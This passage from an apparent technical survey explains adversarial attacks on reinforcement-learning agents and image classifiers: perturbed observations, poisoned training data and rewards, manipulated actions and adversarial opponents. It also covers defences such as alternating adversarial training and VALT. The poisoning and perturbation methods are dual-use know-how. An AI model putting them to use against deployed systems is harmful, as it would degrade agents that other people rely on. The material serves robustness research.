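More attempts also lower the reported score by chance, because it is the lowest one found. Suppose all the attackers for a victim were equally good and its return had a standard deviation of 1,000 across episodes. Averages over 20 episodes would then have a standard error of 224. The lowest of 70 such averages would typically be about 530 points below the true mean, and the lowest of four about 230 points below, so PPO would appear 300 points stronger. That is enough to reverse some of the close comparisons, but not the gaps of 1,321 to 2,521 points between the two SA-RL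 attackers on the four hardened PPO victims of Ant.

Memory may explain part of those gaps. Nakanishi and colleagues used recurrent PPO victims wherever the original code offered them, and took their PPO attackers from the code of Zhang and colleagues, who matched recurrent victims with recurrent attackers. The SAC settings that Nakanishi and colleagues list include no recurrent layer, and an attacker without memory cannot track what is stored in a recurrent victim's memory. In line with this, the SAC-trained SA-RL attacker was the stronger one for ten of the 20 SAC victims, which have no memory, but for only seven of the 20 PPO victims.

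The strength of a trained attacker depends on more than the size of the search. Zhang and colleagues and, later, Nakanishi and colleagues used the same PPO attack, SA-RL, against undefended PPO victims, but the victims kept higher returns in the later tests on all four robots. On Ant, the victim scored 511 points in the later tests and −872 in the earlier ones. The later search was smaller, but the victims were also different networks. Each group attacked a median victim, chosen from eight in the later study and from 21 in the earlier one.

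None of these attackers had a deterministic actor. SAC also samples its perturbations at random, and it adds a bonus for entropy. For SA-RL, Nakanishi and colleagues set the target entropy to $-n$, where $n$ is the number of components. If each component ranges from −1 to 1, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 per component, so the randomness probably weakened the attacker only slightly at the end of training. The bonus may still have changed what the attacker learned during training. The poor results on Ant are therefore a reason for caution about off-policy attackers in large spaces, but they do not show that DDPG or TD3 would fail there too.

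### When gradient attacks are stronger

The strongest attack was trained with SAC for 20 of the 40 victims, despite the smaller search, and with PPO for 11. For the remaining nine, the strongest attack followed the gradient of a Q-function without training an attacker policy. It was Robust SARSA for two of them and projected gradient descent on the victim's own critic for the other seven.

All nine victims were hardened. In five of the seven cases, the defence trained the victim with simulated perturbations, so its critic estimated the return under continued attack, which is close to $Q^{\pi\circ\chi}$, instead of $Q^\pi$, which ignores future attacks. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that descending such a critic often comes close to an optimal attack. The attacker could therefore use a few gradient steps on the critic instead of doing its own long-term planning.

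An experiment on Ant supports this explanation. Nakanishi and colleagues retrained two of the hardened victims with critics that ignored future attacks, while the policies still learned under perturbation. The strongest attack on both victims then changed from gradient descent on the critic to SA-RL trained with PPO. Under the gradient attack, one victim's score rose from 1,487 to 3,462 after retraining, but the other's fell from 2,757 to 1,902, so the change did not weaken the gradient attack in absolute terms for both.

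The nine cases also show how far the trained attackers were from optimal. On Ant, one hardened victim kept 2,757 points under the gradient attack and at least 3,684 under each of the four trained attackers, so every trained attacker fell at least 927 points short of the damage that was possible. Individual attackers missed far more. For example, the SAC-trained SA-RL attacker left another Ant victim with 4,710 points, while the gradient attack left it with 1,487.

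In three cases, the SAC-trained SA-RL attacker left the victim with a higher average return than it had without an attack. One hardened HalfCheetah victim scored 5,232 under attack and 5,082 undisturbed. An attacker can always choose a perturbation of zero, so an optimal one would never help its victim. A tester can therefore tell that the attacker's training failed when the victim's return rises, but not when it falls moderately. A victim that keeps 4,710 of 6,332 points looks fairly robust, even if a different attack would lower its score much further.

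A tester who has the victim's critic can add the gradient attack with little extra computation, since ten gradient steps per observation were enough in these experiments. An outsider usually can't use this attack, because a deployed agent runs without its critic and developers have no reason to release it. An outsider who sees states and rewards can still train an attacker with SA-RL, though its results depended heavily on the algorithm and the number of attempts.

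## The same method applied to actions, rewards and training data

An attacker can also alter the victim's actions, rewards or training data. Each of these attacks is still an MDP, but the attacker's state, action and limit depend on what it alters. The perturbation is often much smaller than an observation, which helps separate the difficulty of a large action space from the other difficulties of training an attacker.

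| What the attacker alters | Attacker's state | Attacker's action | Limit | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The victim's model and the next data point | A new data point, 1 to 30 numbers | A cost for large changes | DDPG |
| Rewards | The victim's Q-table and its latest step | One number | A maximum size | TD3 |
| Actions | The environment's state | One number per control | A mixing weight | DDPG |
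| A single image | None, since the image never changes | 3,072 numbers | An $\ell_\infty$ budget | Modified SAC |
| Its own moves in a game | Both players' observations | Its own controls | The rules of the game | PPO |

The attack MDP for observations required a fixed victim, but attacks on training data and rewards target a victim that is still learning. Adding the victim's current model to the attacker's state removes this requirement. The victim's update rule then acts as the transition function for the model, mapping the current model and the poisoned input to the next model.

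### A stream of training data

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a victim that learns from one data point at a time. At step $t$ the victim has a model $\theta_t$ and a new point $z_t$ arrives. The attacker sees both and passes on an altered point $a_t$, from which the victim computes $\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,a_t)$. The attacker tries to keep the discounted sum of these costs low:

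$$\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t).$$

The first term measures how far the victim's model is from the attacker's goal, and the second measures the size of the change to the data. There is no norm ball, so no projection is needed. The attacker may make a large change whenever its later benefit outweighs the penalty for its size.

The attacker does not know which data will arrive next. The DDPG attacker trains once, before the attack, on simulated streams drawn from 1,000 earlier points, and then keeps its policy fixed. The other attacker uses nonlinear programming to plan during the attack. At each step, it draws one possible future of $h$ points, computes the best sequence of $h$ alterations, applies only the first and plans again. This planning requires a formula for the update rule $f$, whereas DDPG only needs to observe the rule's effects.

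In a small test, the victim kept two cluster centres and moved them slightly towards each new point. The data came from two bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The cluster centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker's targets for them were −3 and +3. Without an attack, the total cost was 3,643. The planner reduced it to 1,265 and DDPG to 1,267, close to the 1,256 reached by an attacker that knew all future data. A greedy attacker, which minimised only the current cost, had a total cost of 3,372.

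The greedy attacker failed because a single point has little effect on the model. Suppose a centre is at +2 and the next point is at +1. With the test's settings, the unaltered point would move the centre inwards by 0.01. The greedy attacker shifts the point outwards by only about 0.1, which reduces the centre's inward movement by 0.001. DDPG and the planner made large changes early on to bring the centres close to their targets, then smaller ones to hold them there.

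Zhang, Zhu and Lessard then tested the attacks on ten tasks with real data, where the victims learned either clusters or a linear classifier. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven tasks where it could look 80 steps ahead, and DDPG came close on most of them. On the other three, computing time limited the planner to 20 steps, and DDPG did better. Each method had 24 hours to attack 300 points, which gave the planner up to five minutes per point. A trained DDPG attacker needs only one pass through its actor per point, so its main advantage over planning is speed during the attack.

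The greedy attack did poorly on all ten tasks, but it is a weak comparison for the linear classifiers. The first term of their cost function, as the paper defines it, depends on the model before the update, which the current alteration cannot affect. A greedy attacker would therefore leave the data unchanged.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also bound the attacker's loss from not knowing the data distribution. If the attacker's estimate differs from the true distribution by $\epsilon$, summed over all possible points, and the cost per step is at most $C$, the loss is at most $\gamma C\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $9{,}900\,C\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Since the total cost at that $\gamma$ cannot exceed $100\,C$, the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.01.

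These attackers had small states as well as small actions. The paper compresses 784-pixel images to 30 numbers, and none of its victims has more than 60 parameters. If the victim were a neural network with 166,000 weights, the size of Russo and Proutiere's MountainCar actor, the attacker's networks would need all those weights as input.

### Poisoned rewards

Changing a reward requires only one number per step. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attack a victim that stores its Q-values in a table. The attacker changes each reward from $r_t$ to $r_t+\delta_t$, with $|\delta_t|\le\Delta$, so that the victim learns to prefer certain target actions in certain states. The attacker observes the victim's latest step and the whole Q-table, and tries to minimise the number of steps at which the table does not yet favour every target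 action. This count gives little guidance during training, so the attacker uses TD3 to minimise a smoother quantity, the amount by which the Q-values of the wrong actions still exceed those of the target actions.

The attack is impossible if $\Delta$, the most the attacker can change any reward, is small enough. Such changes move the Q-values by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run. The attacker can lower the best action's value and raise another's by at most that much each, so it cannot close a gap of more than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. In a five-state chain with $\gamma=0.9$ and the goal at the right-hand end, the victim is safe if $\Delta$ is below 0.0069.

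The attacker wants the victim to walk into the wall at the left-hand end and to move right everywhere else. An attacker that ignores the Q-table and adds a fixed bonus to the reward for each state and action has to wait for the victim to reach the left-hand end by chance, and this wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An attacker that reads the Q-table can lure the victim to the left first and teach it the remaining actions on the way back. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' hand-written attack of this kind imposed the target policy after about 30 steps at $\Delta=1$. A hand-written attack that ignored the table took 9,430 steps at $\Delta=0.2$. Part of this gap is due to the difference in budget, since reading the table gave no advantage at $\Delta=0.1$.

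TD3 improved the hand-written attack from 30 steps to 13 by learning a correction to add to it. But the victim in these experiments replaced 90 per cent of its old estimate at every update. Attacking a victim with a lower, more usual learning rate would need much larger changes to its rewards or many more visits to each state.

Without the hand-written attack as a starting point, TD3 never taught the victim all the target actions in any of four experiments, on chains of 6 and 12 states and on a 10 × 10 grid with two different targets. Each training run lasted five million steps, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues had tuned TD3's settings on the six-state chain. They suspect that random changes to the reward rarely led the victim to the more remote target states, so the attacker did not learn how to act there. An action with a single component can therefore still be hard to learn if the useful sequences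 of actions are long and rare. Starting from a reasonable attack helps for the same reason as Russo and Proutiere's guided noise. On one of the grid targets, TD3 starting from the hand-written attack cut the time that attack needed from about 1,000 steps to 500.

The attack also worked on a DQN victim that had already learned CartPole and was still training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the victim's network to keep the attacker's state small. The victim's performance fell much faster under the TD3 attacker than under an attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward, turning each +1 into −0.1.

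Few real attackers could read a victim's Q-table. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attacker that sees only how the victims interact with the environment. The victims learn the same task one after another, so the attacker can use what it learns from earlier victims against later ones. It incurs a penalty proportional to the size of each reward change, and a fixed penalty for each step on which a victim departs from the target policy.

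### Perturbed actions

An attacker that sits between a controller and its motors has to choose only as many numbers as there are controls, which is three for Hopper and eight for Ant. For a fixed deterministic victim and a perturbation $\delta$ of its action, the value to the attacker is

$$Q^\chi(s,\delta)=-\,Q^{\pi+\chi}\big(s,\pi(s)+\delta\big),$$

where $\pi+\chi$ is the victim's policy with the attacker's perturbations added. This resembles Russo and Proutiere's identity for false observations, but the victim's network no longer stands between the attacker's choice and its effect. The critic has to supply only eight slopes on Ant, as in their white-box algorithm, and the attacker does not need the victim's gradients.

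*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two attacks on the victim's actions. In the first, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the victim's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$, which resembles an occasional shove. In the second, the robot always carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight. For example, if the victim commands +1, the adversary commands −1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the blended command is 0.8. A blend of two permitted commands is also permitted, so $\alpha$ serves as the perturbation budget and the adversary needs no projection.

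The victim in this method keeps learning and trains together with the adversary, using a version of DDPG. A single critic estimates the return of the two combined, and the victim's actor climbs its slope while the adversary's actor descends it. The gradient with respect to the adversary's weights $\psi$ is

$$\nabla_\psi J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\psi\bar\mu_\psi(s)\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big],$$

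where $\bar\mu_\psi$ is the adversary's actor. In the replacement attack, the slope is taken at the adversary's own action, which the robot carries out on only one step in ten at $\alpha=0.1$. The critic may therefore be less accurate there than at the victim's action. In the blended attack, both actors use the slope at the action that the robot really carries out.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the victim may have to randomise to defend itself optimally against the blended attack, and DDPG's deterministic actor cannot randomise. Against the replacement attack, some deterministic policy is always optimal. This difference matters only when the victim can adapt. If the victim is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy under either attack.

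Tessler and colleagues tested the trained victims' robustness by changing the robots' masses and replacing some of the victims' actions with random ones. They did not test the victims against a newly trained attacker or measure how much damage the adversaries could do. On most tasks, both kinds of victim did better than one trained with ordinary DDPG, even without any disturbance. On InvertedPendulum, where the victim balances a pole, training with the replacement attack made the victim perform worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for it to learn the task. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm for the replacement setting that needs close to the minimum possible data. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies the approach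 to drones, with plain DDPG as the special case $\alpha=0$.

With so few components, an attacker can also search the action space directly. In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) do this to a victim that is still learning. When the victim's action is close enough to the one the attacker wants to teach, the attacker leaves it alone. Otherwise, the attacker substitutes the worst action it can find, so that every other choice appears to turn out badly. The attacker is limited in how often it can intervene, but each substitution can be any size.

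The attacker finds bad actions without knowing the environment by dividing the action space into a binary tree of regions. It follows the branches where the value could be lowest and splits a region after trying it often enough. Luo and colleagues prove that the number of interventions grows more slowly than the number of training steps if the victim's learning algorithm is efficient. They tested the attack on victims trained with DDPG, PPO and TD3. The method relies on a small action space. Halving the range of each of Ant's eight controls produces 256 regions, but doing the same to its 111 sensor readings would produce far too many to search.

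### A single image and a single step

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, September 2026) presents RIBA, an attack on image classifiers that combines a large perturbation with the shortest possible episode. The attacker submits an altered image and receives the probability the classifier gives to each class. Its reward is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class, so a positive reward means the attack has succeeded.

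RIBA is a modified version of SAC. Each episode ends after one step, so the critic only has to predict the immediate reward and needs no bootstrapping or target networks. The image stays the same, so neither the actor nor the critic needs a state as input. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the actor is a list of 3,072 means and 3,072 standard deviations, and the critic has a single hidden layer of six units. A scaled tanh keeps the perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The attacker starts from scratch on every image and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. Because it stores and reuses all earlier attempts, it can update the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times after each query.

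The table compares RIBA with two attacks based on random search. SimBA adds or subtracts one random direction at a time, and Square Attack adds random coloured squares. The query counts include only successful attacks, and each attack was limited to 10,000 queries per image.

| Classifier and images | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
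| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA needed the fewest queries on the small CIFAR-10 images, but Krone and colleagues had tuned it on the CIFAR-10 classifier and used the other attacks with their recommended settings. On ImageNet, RIBA needed more queries on average than Square Attack against both classifiers, and its median was lower only against ViT-B/16. It did better on difficult images. On the 5 per cent of images that were hardest for each attack against Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779.

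RIBA's attacker still chose only 3,072 numbers when the images were larger. An Inception-v3 image has 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, so the attacker enlarged the resulting pattern to fit.

Even 3,072 components are far too many to explore fully in 50 queries. If the effect of a perturbation were linear, 50 queries in random directions would reveal enough of the gradient to achieve about 13 per cent of the maximum effect. Undefended classifiers evidently fail well below the maximum effect. A classifier hardened against attacks was much more resistant. RIBA fooled it on only 18 of 100 images, the same number as projected gradient descent, which had access to the classifier's gradients.

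SAC had trouble with 111 components on Ant, yet RIBA works with 3,072. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but RIBA's critic avoids several sources of error. It doesn't have to estimate later steps or generalise to other states, and the reward has no noise because the classifier always gives the same output for the same image. The amount of exploration still matters. With SAC's usual target entropy of $-n$, here −3,072, RIBA needed 306 queries on average. A target of −3 reduced this to 107. By the same calculation as for SA-RL, the higher target raises the typical standard deviation per component from about 0.09 to 0.24, measured before the tanh.

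### Opponents in games

In a game with several players, an attacker can harm the victim by the way it plays. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies contests between an attacker and a fixed victim, such as sumo wrestling between two simulated humanoids. The attacker sees both players' observations and controls its own body, limited only by the rules and physics of the game. It cannot edit the victim's observations, but it can affect what the victim sees by moving.

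Jiang and colleagues train the attacker with PPO. The objections to stochastic policy gradients are weaker here because a body has far fewer controls than an image has pixels. Discarding old data is also less of a drawback, because a simulator can easily generate new games.

Choosing the reward is harder. Early attackers of this kind received a reward for winning, but Jiang and colleagues argue that this ignores the victim's particular weaknesses. They have a language model write several candidate reward functions. In sumo, these can include a bonus for unbalancing the victim. The attacker trains briefly with each candidate, a second language model uses the training statistics to pick the best one, and the first model writes new candidates based on it.

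After training with the chosen reward, the attacker concentrates on the few states where replacing the victim's action with a random one would lower the victim's return the most. A separate policy learns to identify these states. In them, the attacker earns extra reward for moves that change the victim's next observation only slightly but its next action a great deal. The attacker estimates both changes with models trained on recorded play. This reward term encourages small perturbations, replacing a fixed limit on their size.

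Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods for training adversarial opponents. But a win is harder to interpret than a drop in return caused by small changes to observations, because an opponent can also win by playing the game well.

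## Training victims against a learned attacker

Developers can also use a learned attacker to harden the victim by training the victim against it. The victim then changes as it learns, but the attack MDP requires a fixed victim. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues resolved this conflict by training the attacker and victim in turns, a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

### Taking turns

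Each round of ATLA has two halves.

1. The attacker stays fixed. The victim plays a batch of steps on the attacker's false observations, then updates its policy to raise its return.
2. The victim stays fixed. The attacker plays a batch of steps against it, then updates its own policy to lower that return.

The victim and the attacker both learn with PPO, each with its own policy and value networks. Their batches are equally long, so half of all environment steps go into training the attacker. When Nakanishi and colleagues repeated the method, a victim on HalfCheetah needed 10 million steps, compared with 5 million for ordinary PPO, and a victim on Ant needed 20 million instead of 10 million. Learning under attack also converges more slowly. On the three smaller robots, Zhang and colleagues trained their ATLA victims for 5 million steps and their ordinary ones for 2 million.

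Robustness also doesn't improve steadily. One Hopper victim scored 3,181 points under the Robust Sarsa attack after 80 per cent of its training, but only 2,244 at the end.

Training a victim against a weak attacker offers little protection. Pattanaik and colleagues trained victims against a gradient attack on the critic. Zhang and colleagues later tested this defence with much stronger attacks, and the victim's return fell to 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d. Undefended victims did better, with returns of 636 and 1,086.

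### Partial observability and memory

Even with the attacker fixed, the victim faces a *partially observable* MDP, because the attacker can report the same false state from several true ones. Suppose the goal is in cell 5 of a corridor, and the attacker reports cell 3 both when the victim is in cell 4 and when it is in cell 6. The victim then can't tell from the report whether to go left or right. The best policy in such an MDP generally depends on past observations and actions. For example, a victim that knows it was in cell 2 two moves ago can rule out cell 6.

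Zhang and colleagues showed on their grid with traps that memory helps the victim. A planner for partially observable problems found a policy with only eight memory states that almost cancels the effect of the optimal attack. Such planners can't handle problems as large as controlling a simulated robot, so for those the victim used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

Russo and Proutiere had already tested a victim with memory in 2019. On CartPole it lost 13.8 per cent of its return under attack, while a victim without memory lost 16.5 per cent. That difference is small enough that another training run might remove it.

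The later results suggest that memory helps mainly when the victim has trained under attack. The table gives the lowest average return across six kinds of attack that Zhang and colleagues tried, including their trained attackers. The smoothness penalty is a separate defence that discourages the victim from changing its action when its observation changes slightly.

| How the victim trained | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
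|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Adding memory to ATLA raised the worst-case return on all four robots, by 248 to 1,006 points. Without ATLA, adding memory had a smaller effect on each robot, and it lowered the worst-case return on HalfCheetah.

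### Smoothing the victim instead

The smoothness penalty is a form of *regularisation*, an extra term in the training loss that favours some solutions over others. In the version that Nakanishi and colleagues use, the term is a multiple of

$$\max_{\bar s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\bar s)\big),$$

the largest change in the victim's action distribution that any allowed false state can cause. A few gradient steps find the maximum approximately, so the defence needs no attacker policy and no extra environment steps. It follows the same reasoning as the smoothness bound on an attack's damage.

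Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses in a victim. Its network may be too sensitive to small changes, and its policy may rely too heavily on its observations being true. Smoothing addresses the first, and alternating training addresses the second.

On Ant, training with the penalty alone left the victim with 2,511 points, while ATLA without the penalty left it with 33. This is probably because ATLA's attacker has to choose 111 numbers against a victim that keeps changing, so it misses weaknesses that a later search with over a hundred attackers finds. The penalty uses the victim's own gradients, which give the sensitive directions without trial and error.

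However, the smoothness penalty can lower a victim's return when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, it cut that return from 7,117 to 3,632. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues tried increasingly large penalties, but none made the victim as robust as the ATLA victims with memory, and the largest reduced its return without an attack to 1,436. Combining the penalty with ATLA and memory gave the highest worst-case return on all four robots, and the HalfCheetah victim still scored 6,157 without an attack.

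### Old data about a different victim

An off-policy attacker should need fewer steps because it can reuse old data, but that data becomes misleading as the victim changes. The attacker's replay buffer stores $(s,\bar s,\bar r,s')$, and both $\bar r$ and $s'$ depend on how the victim responded to $\bar s$. After an update, the victim may respond differently to the same false state.

Suppose shifting one sensor reading used to lower the victim's score by 10 points, but after further training lowers it by only 1. If the buffer holds ten old records of this shift for every new one, the critic learns an average drop of 9.2 points, and the attacker keeps using a perturbation that hardly works any more. Recomputing the critic's targets does not help, because the recorded outcomes themselves are outdated. PPO avoids most of the problem by discarding its data after each update.

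Nakanishi and colleagues tested a compromise in which the victim learns with SAC and the attacker with PPO. On HalfCheetah, the victim needed only 1 million steps, but its attacker needed another 5 million. On Ant, the victim needed 3 million steps and the attacker another 10 million.

Records of the form $(s,a,r,s')$ do not go out of date in this way, so a critic that takes the victim's action as input can keep learning from old steps. Such a critic also gives the attacker the value of every false state, by the identity behind Russo and Proutiere's white-box algorithm. An actor-critic victim already has a critic with these inputs. That critic only needs training targets computed on the assumption that the attack will continue.

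### Finding the attacker in the victim's critic

Nakanishi and colleagues build on this in VALT, or virtual alternative training. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the victim's critic, and let

$$U(s,\bar s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\bar s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

be the return the victim can expect if the true state is $s$ but it sees $\bar s$. The strongest attacker would always show the $\bar s$ with the lowest $U$. VALT softens this by letting the attacker choose at random from a distribution $\chi(\cdot|s)$ and penalising it for departing from $p$, the uniform distribution over the norm ball. In each state, the attacker minimises

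$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim\chi}\big[U(s,\bar s)\big]+\beta\,D(\chi\,\|\,p),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The full objective also includes SAC's entropy bonus for the victim, omitted here.

If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best attacker has a simple formula. The probabilities must sum to one, so at the minimum the derivative of the objective with respect to $\chi(\bar s|s)$ has to be the same for every false state:

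$$U(s,\bar s)+\beta\log\frac{\chi(\bar s|s)}{p(\bar s|s)}+\beta=\text{constant}.$$

Solving for $\chi$ gives

$$\chi(\bar s|s)=\frac{p(\bar s|s)\,e^{-U(s,\bar s)/\beta}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two false states, which would leave the victim with 40 and 48 points. At $\beta=4$, the attacker shows the worse one 88 per cent of the time. At $\beta=8$ this falls to 73 per cent, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it rises to 100 per cent.

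Substituting this attacker into the objective gives the value of the state,

$$V(s)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim p}\big[e^{-U(s,\bar s)/\beta}\big].$$

In the example with $\beta=4$, this value is 42.3, between the worst case of 40 and the average of 44. The victim's critic uses it in its target, $r+\gamma V(s')$. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed victim, repeating this update converges. The attacker's value is then exactly the negative of the victim's, so the attacker doesn't need a separate critic.

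The formula is hard to use directly on Ant, because finding $Z$ requires averaging over a 111-dimensional ball. A version called VALT-SOFT therefore fits a network to the distribution. This network is still an attacker policy, but it learns only from the victim's critic and the states in the replay buffer, so it needs no extra environment steps. Resetting the network every 1,000 or 2,000 steps made training slightly more stable. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the resets keep it from settling on a local optimum.

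The other version, VALT-EPS, has no attacker network. It uses a different measure $D$, for which the best distribution has a sharp peak at the worst false state and is almost flat elsewhere. VALT-EPS approximates this by choosing the worst false state with probability $\kappa$ and a random one otherwise. To find the worst one, it starts at a random point in the ball and takes two projected gradient steps,

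$$\bar s\leftarrow\Pi\big(\bar s-\eta\,\nabla_{\bar s}Q(s,\mu(\bar s))\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the victim's mean action, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the false state to the norm ball around $s$. The probability $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1 during training.

In both versions, the victim's actor also trains on false states. It receives a false state $\bar s$ sampled from the attacker, chooses an action based on it, and is updated to raise $Q(s,a)$ in the true state $s$. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed the attacker from this part of training on Ant, the victims averaged only 3 points with VALT-EPS and 993 with VALT-SOFT, even without attacks. They attribute this to the critic's estimates, which became increasingly pessimistic because they still accounted for attacks that the actor had never learned to handle.

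### Worst-case returns and training steps

The next table gives the lowest average return under any attack that Nakanishi and colleagues tested, with training steps in millions in brackets. The first five rows show SAC victims and the last two PPO victims. The steps for alternating training include the attacker's.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
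| Smoothness penalty | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| Alternating with a PPO attacker | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |
| PPO, smoothness penalty | 2,839 (5) | 1,528 (5) | 281 (5) | 3,196 (10) |
| PPO, ATLA | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |

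VALT's clearest success is on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS kept 4,647 points after 1 million steps and ATLA kept 3,504 after 10 million. On Ant, VALT-SOFT kept 2,757 points, fewer than the 3,196 kept by a PPO victim with the smoothness penalty, but that victim trained for more than three times as long. The gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error because VALT-SOFT's return varied widely between episodes. On Hopper, the undefended SAC victim already kept 2,979 points, so a defense had little room to improve on it. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone did best.

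The ATLA victims in this comparison seem to have been weaker than the original ones trained by Zhang and colleagues. Under the same attack, SA-RL trained with PPO, they scored 3,504 on HalfCheetah and 2,726 on Ant, while the originals scored 5,058 and 3,765. The original ATLA victim's worst score on HalfCheetah, 4,806, is slightly higher than VALT-EPS's worst score, although it came from a different set of attacks. The evidence that VALT needs fewer steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes victims more robust.

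Fewer environment steps do not necessarily mean less computation. VALT-EPS must run projected gradient descent during every update. Running it for every action as well would have been too slow, so the victim collects its data under uniformly random perturbations.

VALT-EPS also reduced the undisturbed return on HalfCheetah, from 10,985 to 6,027. On Ant, the undisturbed return with VALT-SOFT was 6,719, slightly above the undefended victim's 6,583.

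On some robots, VALT also depends on the smoothness penalty. Without it, VALT-SOFT's worst-case return on Ant fell from 2,757 to 74. But on Walker2d, adding the penalty to VALT-EPS lowered the worst-case return from 3,442 to 323. For each robot, Nakanishi and colleagues reported whichever setting was more robust, which probably inflates the results of every method that had this choice.

### Over-pessimism and mismatched data

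The victim's old data still correctly record how the environment behaved, but they may cover the wrong states. If nobody attacks the victim while it collects data, the replay buffer contains few of the bad states that a long attack leads to. The critic can still estimate the effect of an attack at each stored state, but it has little data on what happens after several attacked steps.

Nakanishi and colleagues measured this effect on HalfCheetah, using VALT-SOFT without the smoothness penalty. A victim that collected all its data undisturbed earned 9,083 points without an attack, but 1,290 in the worst case. One attacked half the time earned 7,782 and 2,660, and one attacked all the time earned 6,100 and 3,329.

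Constant attack can fail in the opposite way, by making the victim's critic too pessimistic. A victim that faces a strong attacker before it can walk gathers little experience of walking well, and its critic may estimate low returns whatever the victim does. Nakanishi and colleagues found that this could make VALT-SOFT break down on Ant, and used an even mix of attacked and undisturbed data for their main results. Constant attack gave a slightly higher median worst-case score, 2,908 against 2,757, but three of its eight training runs ended with poor policies, compared with the usual two.

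Introducing the attack gradually worked better. The attacker's choices were almost random at the initial penalty weight of $\beta = 1{,}000$ and became more harmful as the weight fell to 4. All runs learned stably under this schedule, and the median victim scored 3,022 points in the worst case. Nakanishi and colleagues still regard the mismatch between stored data and the states the current policy visits as a central problem for off-policy defences.

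### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Lowering $\beta$ over time strengthens the attack in every state, but the same perturbation can be harmless in one state and fatal in another. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge in their 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks. If the bridge is the only route to the goal, scrambling the victim's observations on it makes the task impossible, and further training is useless. But if there is a slightly longer detour, the victim can learn to take it when the attack near the bridge is strong.

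Their method limits the attack separately in each state. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best return achievable without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack. An attack preserves a share $\lambda$ of the reward if a victim adapted to it can still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\lambda\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

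If the clean return is 100, the worst-case return is 20 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must still be achievable under the attack.

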